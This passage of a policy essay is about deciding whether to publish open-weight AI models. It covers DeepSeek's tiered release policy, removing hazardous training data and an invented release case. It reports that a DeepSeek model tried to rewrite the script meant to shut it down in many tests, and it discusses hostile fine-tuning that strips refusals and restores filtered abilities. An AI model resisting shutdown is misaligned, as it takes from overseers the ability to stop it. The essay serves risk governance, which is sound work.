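Capabilities can increase quickly between releases. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) dates GLM-5.2 to June 2026 and GLM-5.3 to August. Z.ai's score on the harder of Anthropic's tests rose from zero with GLM-5.2 to 4% with GLM-5.3. That increase is enough that someone who tried GLM-5.3 on 50 similar programs could expect to take control of about two, compared with none using the older model.

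Developers can also make a release seem to add less risk by choosing what to compare it with. For example, two companies might each make their own release seem harmless by saying that the other is about to publish an equally capable model. A regulator should compare a model only with those whose weights people can already download. It should also consider what hardware the model needs, since a weaker model that runs on a laptop may add more risk than its score suggests.

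One remedy is to also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on 1 January 2026, and to set a level of danger that no release may reach, even if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one. This works only until somebody releases a model that reaches that level. After that, the next developer can truthfully say that its equally dangerous model adds very little risk, and the regulator would do better to work on defences.

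### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page policy summary that applies the marginal-risk test to its own models. DeepSeek has long released its models with open weights and, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, intends to continue. The company argues that open weights help research and the economy, make models more transparent and strengthen society's defences.

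The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and assigns the new model to a tier.

| Tier in one risk area | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
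|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a recorded safety margin, and committee approval |

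A red line marks a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

Ranking each area separately is one of the policy's best features, because an average would hide that a model with a middling overall score could still be the best in the world at one dangerous task. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the overall ranking does not decide the tier.

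DeepSeek also gives separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. Before publishing, it tests the model without the hosted version's filters, since downloaders won't have them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% without them.

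A hostile user who downloads the model can turn off the filters and also train away the refusals built into the weights. None of the published accounts mentions DeepSeek testing for this kind of retraining. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, lists three questions that DeepSeek answers before a release: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available on the release channel reduce the risk enough. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people differently from one that also tends to. That distinction makes sense for assessing the risk of accidents, but a model's harmless tendencies give little protection against a user who can retrain it.

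### Who decides, and what the tiers leave open

DeepSeek needs its ethics committee's approval to publish the weights of any model in L2 or L3. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. Wasil and colleagues proposed a similar committee in 2023, but with members from technical safety, governance and security. DeepSeek's committee gives votes to people whose teams may want the model released, though the policy keeps the staff who evaluate a model separate from those who manage its release.

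GLM-5.3 shows how much the tiers leave to judgement. It was stronger than other open models at hacking and somewhat weaker than the leading closed ones, so DeepSeek's policy would probably have put it in L2 for cyberattacks. The policy would not have forbidden its release. The decision would have depended on the red-line analysis, for which DeepSeek relies on expert opinion and sets no numerical limits. DeepSeek does not promise to publish the full analysis, but it will state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it released the model.

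The tiers reduce the problem of small steps but don't remove it. L1 releases can't raise the best open score, since each is weaker than a model already available. An L2 release does raise it, and then becomes the comparison for the next model. The boundary of L3 also moves as closed models improve, so a hacking ability that matched the leading ones in April might count as L2 by December. Only the red lines stay fixed, so they determine how strict a policy of this kind is.

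It is also unclear whether the policy is still in force. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, reported that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website on 4 December, the day after it appeared. The article included screenshots of the page from both days and described the contents from copies that readers had saved. It gave no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews described the policy a day later without mentioning its removal.

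The only evidence of the removal comes from one outlet, though its screenshots are fairly convincing. DeepSeek may have dropped the policy, or it may have been correcting the document. Because the framework is internal, the company could also keep applying it without publishing it. Someone drafting a rule can still borrow the design but can't rely on it as a commitment, because a company can withdraw a promise at any time. That is a good reason to put such terms into a binding agreement.

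### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also publish a model's weights but withhold some information by removing it from the training data. This resembles publishing a paper without its most sensitive section, except that the developer has to decide what to remove before it has a finished model to examine.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reported on launch day that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot's new methods had added 57.5 points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

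The reduction is small, probably because hacking draws on ordinary programming knowledge. A model that understands how a browser manages memory can work out how to abuse it, and no developer wants to remove that understanding from a coding model. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced steps to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Removal seems to work better when harm depends on specialised facts. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of their models' training data. These models did much worse on questions about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, and about as well on unrelated questions. They also withstood far more hostile retraining aimed at teaching them the material than did models that had learned it and then been trained to suppress it. But they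 could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get around the filter.

Retraining can also restore an ability that a developer tried to prevent by filtering the training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues found this in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) when they fine-tuned the DNA model Evo 2 on public virus sequences. Restoring the ability should be much harder if the missing data is scarce or secret, which is one reason to combine filtering with controlled access to the most sensitive experiments. According to *Media Monitor*, a recent preprint found that none of the tamper-resistance methods it tested withstood every attack.

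A regulator should therefore give a developer credit for removal only after trying to undo it. Testers could fine-tune the model on any public material that covers the gap, measure it again and use the higher score. Moonshot's three figures are a good example of what to report, because without the 33% readers couldn't tell how little of the gain the removal had cancelled.

### A worked release decision

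In this invented case, a European company finishes a model called Tern and wants to publish its weights. The regulator applies DeepSeek's tiers, with some of the additions suggested above. Tern's refusals are trained away before testing, and the company has already filtered its training data to remove papers on how viruses spread.

| Risk area | Tern | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
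|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: complete attacks in 400 attempts | 60 (15%) | 40 (10%) | 120 (30%) | L2 |
| Biology: planning tasks solved out of 200 | 66 (33%) | 70 (35%) | 110 (55%) | L1 on paper, handled as L2 |

In biology, Tern at first solved only 40 of the 200 tasks. After testers fine-tuned it on public papers about viruses, it solved 66, so fine-tuning undid much of the protection that removal had provided. The regulator uses the second score, which is below the strongest open model's 70, but chance alone could easily produce a four-task gap. When a score is too close to a boundary to tell which side it falls on, the regulator uses the stricter tier.

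The regulator set the red line for biology before Tern's training began. Tern must not help people without laboratory training to plan the production of a listed virus to a professional standard. Volunteers write plans with either Tern or the strongest open model, and specialists mark them without knowing which model was used. The specialists find no clear difference between the two sets of plans, and none of the plans comes close to the standard, so biology is no reason to withhold the weights.

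Cyber is harder to decide. The red line is that no more than one in twenty people without security training should be able to use the model to break into a fully updated small-business network. Twenty volunteers try for a week with Tern, and three succeed. None succeed with the strongest open model. Twenty people is a small sample, but the regulator fixed the limit in advance and Tern is over it. The three who succeeded all used flaws in the same two remote-access programs, and the programs' makers had not known about those flaws.

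The regulator also compares Tern with its fixed baseline, the best open model on 1 January 2026, which scored zero on the same cyber test. Tern scores five points above the current best but fifteen above the baseline, which strengthens the case for waiting.

The company can't publish the biology part of the weights and keep back the cyber part, so the stricter result decides for the whole model. The decision reads as follows:

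- **Release:** Tern's weights stay private. The company may offer monitored hosted access to the public from 1 March 2027, and must give the makers of the two remote-access programs access at once.
- **Review date:** 1 September 2027, six months after hosted access begins.
- **Judge:** the EU's AI Office, advised by testers that it appoints and the company does not pay.
- **Test at review:** twenty new volunteers repeat the exercise on networks with the latest updates. If no more than one succeeds, the company may publish.

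The company commits to these terms, and the AI Office makes them binding. If another developer publishes an open-weight model that is as capable at hacking as Tern before September, the AI Office must review the decision within two weeks, because withholding Tern would no longer keep that ability scarce.

If two or more volunteers succeed in September, the AI Office can extend the delay, but it has to name the repairs still missing and set another date. For instance, it could find that both software makers have issued updates but many small businesses have not installed them. Another three months might then be justified if somebody is helping those businesses update. If nobody is, the AI Office should say so publicly, because waiting would leave the businesses no safer.
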